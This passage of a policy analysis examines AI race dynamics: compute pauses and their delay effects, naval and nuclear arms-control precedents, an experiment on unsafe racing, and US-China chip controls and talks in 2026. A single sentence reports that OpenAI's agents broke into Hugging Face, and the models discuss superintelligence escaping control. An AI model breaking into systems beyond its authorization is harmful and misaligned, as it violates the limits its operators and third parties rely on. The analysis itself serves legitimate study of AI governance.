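The timing of a pause also makes a large difference:

| Length of pause | Delay if the pause begins at the start | Delay if it begins after 15 months |
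|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 10.6 months |

After an early pause, the company has a lot of work left and can do all of it faster. After a late pause, it has only three months' work left, so even twice the research capacity can't save much time. A company that wanted to look restrained without losing much time would therefore pause early. Late pauses aren't always better, though, because they don't reduce the earlier dangers.

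If OpenAI's 11-day pause and Anthropic's six-week delay had come at the start of a takeoff period like this one, they would have pushed back its end by about 4 and 15 days, respectively. They would have cut the danger by about 3% and 11% at first, but by only about 1% and 4% at the end, as the companies caught up with their old schedules.

These results depend on how fast computing power grows. Gan assumes that it quadruples each year. If it only doubled each year and the takeoff period still lasted 18 months at full speed, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the end by 7.6 months instead of 5.2. Real growth may well be slower than Gan assumes, since Josh You of the research organization Epoch AI called a fivefold yearly increase ambitious in 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

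Still, a limit on the share of computing power a company uses for research would weaken quickly. With computing power doubling every six months, a company that halved its research share would be back to the original amount six months later. To keep the amount constant, it would have to halve the share again every six months.

### The same chips can pay for safety

Extra computing power does not have to shorten a pause, because the company can choose to resume at its original pace. In *Risk Ceilings*, Gan points out that a company that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path, month for month, with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. It then finishes after 30 months, a year late, and can use the other seven-eighths for safety research and customers.

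Gan calls one version of this "learn-then-replay". The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats the original path with a much smaller research share. In the strictest plan he calculates, all the computing power that the repeat doesn't need also goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers get nothing for the first two years but lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because so much of the computing power arrives later.

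If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate, a cheaper plan would keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling and delay no stage of development by more than a year. It would need only 7.5 months of learning at the start, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government couldn't yet promise both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delays.

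A company that races after its pause and one that repeats its old schedule would both keep buying chips throughout the pause, so they would look the same from outside until research resumed. To anyone judging a pause, the company's plan for the months afterward therefore matters at least as much as the pause's length.

### Whether this is a stockpile at all

An obvious objection to the arms-race comparison is that missiles sit in silos, while AI chips are busy serving customers. Events in 2026 support this objection. Anthropic had so little spare capacity in the spring that its services often failed. Its attempts to free up computing power accidentally made its coding tool worse at least three times, and one of these faults lasted more than a month, according to Second Thoughts. xAI handed capacity it couldn't use to a competitor, which a country in an arms race wouldn't do with its idle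 weapons.

Chips also lose value much faster than missiles, because they wear out and newer ones outperform them. Transformer cites You's estimate that the H100, Nvidia's mainstream AI chip in 2025, was about three times as good as the older A100. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, the chips it owns today will make up a quarter of its total in a year and about 6% in two years. Storing chips for a future race would waste money.

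However, a company can switch chips from serving customers to research. How much it would gain depends on how it divides its computing power now, which developers mostly keep private. According to a 2025 estimate cited by Transformer, 44% of OpenAI's computing power served customers, close to the 45% Gan assumes. That left a little over half for training and experiments.

With Gan's split, a company that took all the computing power away from its customers would raise its research share from 50% to 95%, but its research would go only about 38% faster, and it would lose the income that pays for the chips. It could get the same speedup by waiting less than six months for new capacity to arrive. The chips that serve customers today are therefore a fairly small reserve, much smaller than the contracts for future capacity, provided the company can pay for those contracts and the builders deliver.

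Some facts about a company's conduct would help show whether it was holding a reserve for racing:

| What to check | Would suggest a reserve for racing | Would suggest otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Chips during a pause | They stand idle or prepare for the next large training run | They serve customers or run safety research |
| New data centers | Far more capacity in single large sites than customers need | Capacity across many sites, growing with customer use |
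| Research after a pause | The old research share returns at once, with far more chips | The share stays low enough to preserve the delay |
| Withheld models | Staff use them to build stronger models | Staff use them only for repairs and safety tests |

The location of data centers is useful evidence because the largest training runs work best with all the chips in one place. In 2025, Transformer reported that Colossus, in Memphis, was thought to be the only data center large enough for a training run about 100 times the size of those used for earlier leading models. But a large site can also serve customers, so its size alone is weak evidence of a large training run.

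OpenAI's September pause addressed the problem of withheld models fairly well, because the company stopped both training its frontier models and using them internally. It addressed research after the pause less well, because OpenAI said it had resumed training but didn't commit to a slower schedule that would have preserved the 11-day delay. An embedded evaluator could have recorded how the chips were used during those 11 days and how much of the company's computing power went back to research afterward.

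## Which dimensions are limited, and who competes on the rest

A developer that pauses training can still buy chips, improve the software around its existing models and win customers. Most limits on a rivalry leave some dimensions free, and the rivals tend to compete harder on those. They can shift the money they save to the free dimensions, and once a rule holds them level on one dimension, they can get ahead only on another.

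Suppose a firm has 100 to spend on two dimensions, such as larger training runs and better tools for its models. Its strength is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, so extra spending on a dimension adds less strength the more the firm already spends on it. The firm does best by spending 50 on each, which gives it a strength of 14.1. If a rule caps the first dimension at 20, the firm spends the other 80 on the second and has a strength of 13.4. The rule cuts spending on the first dimension by 60% but reduces the firm's strength by only 5%.

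The cap would weaken the firm much more if the firm needed both dimensions together. If its strength equaled the smaller of the two amounts, the cap would reduce that strength from 50 to 20, and the firm would have no reason to put more than 20 into the second dimension. A limit therefore raises the return to effort on other dimensions mainly when they can substitute for the limited one.

### Races in numbers and races in quality

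In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in numbers, where each side adds more of the weapons it already has, from races in quality, where each side replaces its weapons with more effective kinds. Huntington thought every arms race begins with numbers and tends to turn toward quality if the rivals can innovate.

A new kind of weapon usually helps the side with fewer weapons most, because it makes part of the other side's lead worthless. In 1858, Britain had 35 sailing battleships to France's 10, but France had concentrated on steam, and each navy had 29 steam battleships. France then moved early to ironclads, and in May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction to Britain's 7. The advantage didn't last, because Britain had more industry. By 1866, Britain led by 19 ironclads to 13, and the two navies soon returned to their old ratio of about three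 to two.

For most of the nineteenth century, the British navy avoided introducing anything that would make its own ships obsolete, but stood ready to copy a rival's innovation quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, replace their own best models every few months. One likely reason is that a new model runs on the same data centers as the old one, so a developer with many chips loses less from innovation than a navy with many wooden ships did. The developer would lose more from a method that made large numbers of chips unnecessary than it does from a new model.

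In AI, the number of chips roughly corresponds to the number of ships in a navy, and research to the quality of their design. But a developer can train a better model by using more chips of the same kind, whereas a navy can't turn twenty old ships into a better design. A limit on chips would therefore also slow competition on quality, at least somewhat.

Huntington considered races in quality less likely to end in war because he expected them to keep the rivals roughly equal. Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, tested this idea on American and Soviet data. He defined a race in numbers as average increases of at least 5% a year for three years, which the rival had to match within one year plus the time it needed to field the weapon. A race in quality required new kinds of weapon to replace old ones about every five years. He found an intense race in numbers from 1949 to 1953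 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968, while the overall competition shifted toward quality. He thought this gave Huntington qualified support. He also noted that each new technology sets off a new race in numbers, and that the French thinker Raymond Aron had seen the race in quality as the main threat to coexistence.

Huntington's reassurance may not apply to AI, because he was worried about war, and an AI model could cause a disaster without anyone starting a war. Gan distinguishes the danger of deploying a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, and assumes that each accounts for half of the total danger when firms race at full speed. Every advance in quality brings some of the second danger. A limit that moved competition from chips to research could therefore make the AI race more dangerous, even though a similar shift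 might have made war less likely in a naval race.

### Four treaties and what they left free

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships. According to EBSCO, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the two largest navies could each have 15 battleships of the maximum size. The US Navy's General Board had protested unsuccessfully against the cuts, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a university lecture.

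The treaty also limited aircraft carriers, but it set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Each cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. GlobalSecurity's article *Treaty Cruiser* explains that this maximum also became the minimum, because rivals that built to the limit would have outgunned a navy with smaller cruisers. The powers began a new race in cruisers and needed two more conferences, in 1927 and 1930, to deal with it. Huntington counts about ten years of cruiser competition between America and Britain before the London Treaty of 1930 ended it.

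The London Treaty closed some gaps but left others. The text, published by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, bans guns larger than 6.1 inches on aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less. But it lets a navy put a landing deck on a cruiser without counting the ship as a carrier, provided the navy didn't design it exclusively as one. Negotiators have to define a type of ship to limit it, and designers can see from the definition what they can still build.

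Still, the naval limits moved the competition to smaller, cheaper ships. The largest cruiser weighed less than a third as much as the largest battleship. Redirecting a race can be worthwhile if the new dimension is less costly or less dangerous than the old one.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support depend on four safeguards: an aggressive program of underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests. President Kennedy accepted these conditions, so a promise to keep building helped get the limit approved. The readiness to resume atmospheric tests was also a reserve, much like the capacity an AI developer keeps in case a pause breaks down.

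America went on to conduct more than 700 underground tests before it stopped in 1992, and the Soviet Union conducted almost 500. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had been a main public concern, but did little to slow weapons development. A limit on releasing AI models could have a similar result. It would reduce the harm the public could do with a model, but would do much less about the danger from a model kept inside the company.

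The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. America had about 1,700 launchers and the Soviet Union about 2,350. The agreement didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. By the late 1970s, America had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles that usually carried ten. Together, these 1,046 missiles could attack about 6,600 separate targets.

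The freeze was not the only cause, because both missiles had entered service before the agreement. Each country also led on a different dimension. Jennings found that the Soviet Union had overtaken America in the number of missiles and bombers by 1970, but still had fewer reentry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. America's lead in warheads made it easier to accept fewer launchers. A rival that agrees to a limit may be limiting the dimension it cares about least.

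The agreement limited missiles but not the warheads on each one, and the extra warheads probably made a nuclear crisis more dangerous than extra missiles would have. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker using every missile would destroy only half of the other side's. With three warheads per missile, it could attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve, so each side would have more reason to fire first.

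The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons program, so the build-up continued on the banned dimension instead of moving to another. Part of the program was run through Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

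| Agreement | What it limited | Where the build-up continued | Open or hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Cruisers | Open |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests and weapons laboratories | Open as a policy, though governments kept some individual tests secret |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Warheads on each missile | Mostly open, though satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile |
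| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | The same weapons | Hidden |

Countries built up their weapons mostly in the open where the treaty allowed it, and in secret where the treaty banned a whole class of weapon and nobody could check. An AI agreement would involve the same choice. If it limited only what outsiders can easily verify, developers could compete openly on everything else, but a ban on all capability research would invite secret work unless inspectors could get inside the companies.

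These four cases are well known partly because the build-up continued, so they may make that outcome look more common than it is. Huntington gives an example that ended better. In 1902, after twelve years of competition, Argentina and Chile restricted their arms and settled their border disputes in the same agreement. With less to fight over, they had less reason to look for gaps in the limits. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to settling a border dispute would be sharing the profits of leading, since it would reduce what each could gain on any dimension.

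### When everyone has to spend more on safety

A rule can also set a minimum on one dimension. In Gan's model, when racing firms have to raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. Both increases use computing power that had served customers, and the firms in the model lose nothing by diverting it.

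If a company depended on its customers and had to keep 45% of its computing power for them, the same rule would instead force it to cut capability research from 50% to 30%. A safety minimum might therefore slow OpenAI and Anthropic, which need their AI revenue, more than Google, which could pay for research out of its advertising profits. Gan doesn't calculate the 45% case, and no such rule exists to test the prediction.

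Some of the extra research in the model is not caused by rivalry. If speed didn't help a firm win the prize, firms facing the 25% rule would still raise their research share from 0.33% to 2.7%, because safety research makes each advance less dangerous and so makes it reasonable to advance somewhat faster. The chance of catastrophe at that share would be only 8%. Competition for the prize causes the rest of the increase, pushing firms to full speed.

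Better safety methods have a similar effect to more safety spending. If researchers learned twice as much from each month of work as Gan assumes, and firms kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 32%. Racing firms would instead devote 95% of their computing power to capability research, and the chance would be 44%. The risk would still fall by a large amount, but racing would cancel more than a quarter of the possible reduction.

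Firms also race at 95% when safety research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, because they would then learn too little from a month's delay to justify it. Outside observers would see the same behavior in both cases, but the chance of catastrophe is 44% in one and 89% in the other, so they can infer little about the danger from a developer's speed alone.

### When better tools can replace a better model

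A limit on large training runs would still let developers improve what surrounds a model, such as search, memory, software tools and checks on its work. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) offers a way to judge how well these improvements could replace a better model. It rates tasks by how many steps depend on each other and how easily someone can notice and correct a mistake. For example, writing software takes many steps, but programmers can run tests and try again. Driving may need only a few simple actions, but a mistake can kill someone before anyone can correct it.

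Take a task with 20 steps in which a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. There are two ways to improve it:

| Change | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% |
| Better model, no second attempt | 95% | 36% |
| Same model, one second attempt after each mistake | 99% | 82% |

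Suppose a model fails at one step in ten. If the system can detect these failures and try again with the same success rate, only 1% of steps still fail, whereas halving the model's error rate would leave 5%. Without a way to detect mistakes, the system can't tell when to retry, so only a better model helps. A limit on training would therefore do little to slow competition in programming and similar work, where mistakes are easier to detect, but would matter more for medicine or driving.

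AI research involves a lot of programming and testing, so tools may replace some training there too. Software that a start-up built around Anthropic's Opus 5 raised the model's score on a test of AI research by almost a third without changing the model itself. This suggests that a limit on training alone would still leave room to compete on research speed, though one test isn't enough to tell how much.

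A limit on the share of computing power that goes to research would push developers to buy more chips, since a firm with twice as many chips could do the same amount of research with half the share. Firms in Gan's model can't respond this way because the chip supply grows at a fixed rate. Real developers choose how many chips to order, so such a limit may increase demand for chips more than it does in the model.

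### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each participant represented a company and played against one other person. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's earlier choices, progress and risk.

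A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. These were the payoffs for one round, in the experiment's own currency:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The winner also received a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A participant who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% group therefore faced a 30% risk.

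Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. The payoffs for a nine-round race suggest one reason why the level of risk had so little effect:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
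|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Expected payoff if both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Expected payoff from choosing Unsafe once, against a rival that always chooses Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Actual share of Unsafe choices after the first round | 64% | 56% | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 10%, both players do slightly better by always choosing Unsafe, so this version isn't a prisoner's dilemma. At the higher maximum risks, both would do far better if neither ever chose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize from a rival that never makes one, and it adds at most a 10% risk of losing everything. The temptation to get slightly ahead is therefore almost as strong at 90% as at 60%.

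After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants responded to their rivals' choices. Among participants who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe than if the rival had also chosen Safe. This is consistent with careless behavior spreading through a race. The link was weaker in the statistical model they had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

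The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment provides some support for the effect in the title, but it should not count for much until somebody repeats it with that effect predicted in advance.

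The experiment can show that ordinary people often match the risky choices of a rival they have never met, even with only a few pounds at stake. They did not need nationalism, investors or a belief in AGI to do this, which makes it more plausible that the structure of a race affects behavior.

The experiment can't show how strongly companies would react. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The participants couldn't talk to each other, sign an agreement or slow down together, and they always knew who was ahead, which AI developers often don't. Executives also have advisers, more time and far more to lose. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group without competition and can't measure how much of the unsafe behavior competition caused.

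The experiment also didn't test whether limiting one dimension shifts competition to others, because participants made only one choice, between safety and speed. A useful follow-up would let them divide a budget among several activities and then limit one activity.

### What each type of developer should do

The models differ most in how they treat followers. Armstrong and colleagues treat a reckless follower as a danger to everyone, while Fudenberg and Koh treat a follower as harmless until it reaches the frontier. The participants' behavior only weakly supports the first view. No public data from 2026 can distinguish between the two views, because outsiders can't see how careful a follower is with its unreleased AI models.

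Huntington's account implies that firms with few chips have reason to look for new methods, while firms with many have reason to rely on scale. Events in 2026 fit this only partly. Chinese developers emphasized efficient models, but Anthropic, which was short of computing power in the spring, took over a giant data center from xAI. Companies can buy or rent what they lack, which navies could rarely do.

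The table lists the main predictions. A developer can belong to more than one type; for example, a leader may also be short of chips.

| Type of developer | What it should compete on | Source of the prediction | Conduct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Research speed, unless it expects its rival to pace after catching up, in which case it should slow down and wait | Fudenberg and Koh | **Untested.** Anthropic reported a delay and OpenAI held back a model, but outsiders don't know which company was ahead or what it expected of the other. |
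| Close follower | Research speed, until it draws level | Fudenberg and Koh | **Untested.** OpenAI and Anthropic both kept advancing, but nobody could see whether either slowed down after catching up. |
| Distant follower | Cheap models for work in which mistakes are easy to correct | *The Task Frontier Race* | Partly fits. Open-weight models gained business customers, though low prices alone could explain this. |
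| Compute-rich firm | The scale of its data centers and training runs | Huntington, applied to chips | Mixed. The big cloud companies spent far more, but xAI handed over capacity that it couldn't use. |
| Compute-poor firm | New methods that need fewer chips | Huntington, applied to chips | Mixed. Chinese developers emphasized efficiency, while Anthropic obtained more computing power. |
| Any firm under a limit on training runs | Better tools and more computing power for running existing models | *The Task Frontier Race*, extended to a limit | **Untested.** No common limit on training exists. |
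| Any firm under a limit on its research share | More chips | The arithmetic of shares | **Untested.** No developer has accepted such a limit. |

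## How governments change the competition

Governments, unlike developers, can punish every company in their territory for racing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 2 by racing when its rival holds back and 1 by racing when its rival races. A fine of more than 2 would therefore make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. But an American fine doesn't apply in China. If it makes an American company hold back while a Chinese rival races, the American company gets 0 and the rival gets 5, which is the outcome American officials say they fear most. That risk gives a government a reason to keep its own companies racing, even if it could stop them.

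### China as an argument against regulation

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *US-China AI Race: AI Policy as Industrial Policy* (2023) that companies invoke the race with China when they lobby, presenting themselves as national champions so that limits on them look like help for a foreign rival.

The argument that the United States must stay ahead of its rivals is still common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that when campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

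Nvidia and Anthropic both cite China but want opposite policies. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said that export controls forced the company to give up a $50 billion market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who use them to train models. This supports AI Now's account, although an argument that serves a company's interests can still be correct.

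There is some evidence that the foreign threat is real. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. Alibaba has announced a plan to work toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers had trained their latest models on Nvidia chips that America bars from export to China. If he is right, the export rules constrain Chinese developers less than they appear to.

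American officials also exaggerate the threat from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). That can't be right, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Rendall and his coauthors think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven) similarly pointed to Chinese policy documents that emphasize cheap models and the use of AI in factories and social work. Alibaba's plans don't settle whether China is racing, because the company's ambitions may differ from the government's.

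One way to judge the China argument is to ask whether the proposed policy would change what China can do, as chip controls would. Exempting American developers from outside audits would at most save them some time and money, without slowing any Chinese developer. The time saved might matter if an audit took months and the American lead was equally short, but a company making this argument should be able to say how long the audit would take.

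### How governments help their own companies

The American and Chinese governments both protect their national industries. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, America subsidizes companies that make chips on its soil and bars recipients from investing in new factories in China for the most advanced chips. In 2024, a congressional commission went further and recommended a government program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb.

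China's national strategy has doubled domestic production of AI chips in a year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. Officials have also told Chinese companies to favor domestic chips for running models. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000.

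This support links competition between companies to competition between states. American controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei's growth gives American companies a reason to ask for looser controls or more help. This can happen without the companies deceiving anyone.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement that calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the term Trump prefers, and a Chinese statement that calls it the "AI Dialogue".

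Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. It isn't clear whether officials also held the separate exchange that both governments had promised for November.

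The military agreement is weak. VOA points out that no written statement after the talks mentioned it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also covers only how armies use AI, so developers can keep competing on all five dimensions, from computing power to safety effort. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. America was also expanding its military use of AI, and in September its defense secretary had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

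After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also opposes any "globalist regulation" and repeated that whoever wins the race wins. Bessent said America "must stay ahead". A government that insists on staying ahead can discuss safety tests with its rival, but it is not offering a mutual slowdown that lets the rival catch up.

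Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's language is more cooperative than Trump's. But a country in second place has more to gain from a shared limit, so his words are weak evidence that China would slow down if America did.

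### Chip controls and chip stockpiles

The clearest stockpiling in AI has taken place in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly accumulated about one million of Nvidia's H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, before America banned their export in April 2025. Klotz's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* reports that the companies had expected the ban since the previous year. Tencent's president later said the company had enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models, according to TweakTown's *China prepares for its AI future without NVIDIA*.

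A company may have reason to stockpile chips even if it thinks a ban is unlikely. Suppose it will need a chip in a year and that today's price is 1. Without a ban, the same chip will cost 0.7 next year because newer ones will be better. With a ban, it will cost 3. Buying now is cheaper on average if the chance of a ban is above about 13%. A threefold price rise is realistic. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, an eight-chip server with Nvidia's more powerful H200 cost about $900,000 in mainland China by the end of October 2026. That was about three times the price a year before.

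Klotz attributes the H20 purchases mainly to demand for computing power, including from Tencent's decision to add DeepSeek's model to its messaging app WeChat. The companies also bought early because they feared American policy, which is a different motive from reacting to how much OpenAI or Google was building.

By 2026, the Chinese government was blocking some of the chips too. Asianet Newsable's *Bytedance Reportedly Tops Chinese Nvidia Chip Buyers* relays a report that ByteDance had stockpiled Nvidia chips in case America cut off supplies, but Chinese regulators barred it from using them in new data centers. About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, nearly as many as Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of the year. Bessent cited a lack of Chinese orders for the H200, but CNA's sources describe strong demand from companies and a government that doesn't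 want to depend on American technology. Their account fits better with the high prices.

If the Chinese government approved the Hong Kong chips, companies could still add a large amount of computing power within months. The government's reluctance so far suggests that it cares more about building a domestic chip industry than about training the strongest models as soon as possible.

Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Singh cites, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. On November 16, America issued a rule to restrict this access, which made a chip inside China more valuable than the same chip in Malaysia. Exporters need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more computing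 power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers.

The effects appeared within weeks. The Chinese start-up Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, in The Straits Times, reports that Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers can't yet meet demand, so the controls are probably slowing Chinese developers for now while helping Chinese chipmakers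 grow.

Richardson's model shows how those two effects could cancel out. If two countries each have a reaction strength of 0.5, a cost burden of 1 and a grievance of 1, each ends up with a stock of 2. The grievance is every reason to build that doesn't depend on the rival's stock.

| Effect of export controls on China | China's final stock | America's final stock |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 2 | 2 |
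| Cost burden rises from 1 to 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Cost burden rises to 1.5 and grievance from 1 to 2 | 2 | 2 |

If export controls only raised costs, the American and Chinese build-ups would both shrink. But if the controls also convinced China that it had to build its own industry whatever America did, both countries could end up building as much as before. Nobody has measured either effect in AI.

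### When a country that is behind takes more risk

Export controls also affect the size of America's lead, and a larger lead doesn't always make a race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that compete to deploy a risky technology. Each learns more over time, partly by luck, and a state that learns enough can deploy the technology safely. Until then it can wait, deploy its most powerful version, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0, the loser gets minus e, and both get minus 1 if there is a disaster. The enmity between the states, e, is between 0 and 1, so losing is always better than disaster.

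Consider a simplified version in which the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. Deploying now carries an 11% risk of disaster, a figure from one of their illustrations. If the attempt fails harmlessly, the laggard still loses. The gamble is worthwhile if enmity, multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends in either victory or disaster, is greater than 11%:

| Enmity | Chance of winning that makes the gamble worthwhile |
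|---|---|
| 0.3 | Above 26% |
| 0.5 | Above 11% |
| 0.9 | Above 1% |

A very hostile laggard will therefore gamble on poor odds. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, with a disaster risk of only 1% in the same illustration. A close race is then safer than one in which the hostile laggard stays behind. But if the laggard is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, it prefers to wait, and letting it catch up increases the danger. By contrast, close races are always the most dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

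Chip controls could therefore make the race safer if they put China so far behind that it gave up, or more dangerous if they kept it slightly behind and increased its hostility. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to justify widening or closing the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model, may work better.

Better safety research, however, can make disaster more likely. In an example from the model with enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version if doing so carries a disaster risk above about 20%, and both always deploy it if the risk is below about 17%. The chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4% when the most powerful version carries a 21% risk, but about 17% when researchers have reduced that risk to 16%. Further improvements then make the race safer again. A country that shares a modest safety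 discovery with its rival could therefore make both worse off, although this happens less easily between bitter enemies, who would have deployed the technology anyway.

### When a pause is in each country's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* asks when two countries would choose a moratorium on superintelligence without any concern for the rest of the world. Each country either races, with a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control if it wins, or pauses to make the technology completely safe. Four other quantities matter:

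- C is how bad a loss of control would be, compared with a safe win worth 1.
- W is the winner's advantage. A country that loses safely gets 1 − W, which is 0 if the winner takes everything.
- Δ is the leader's head start.
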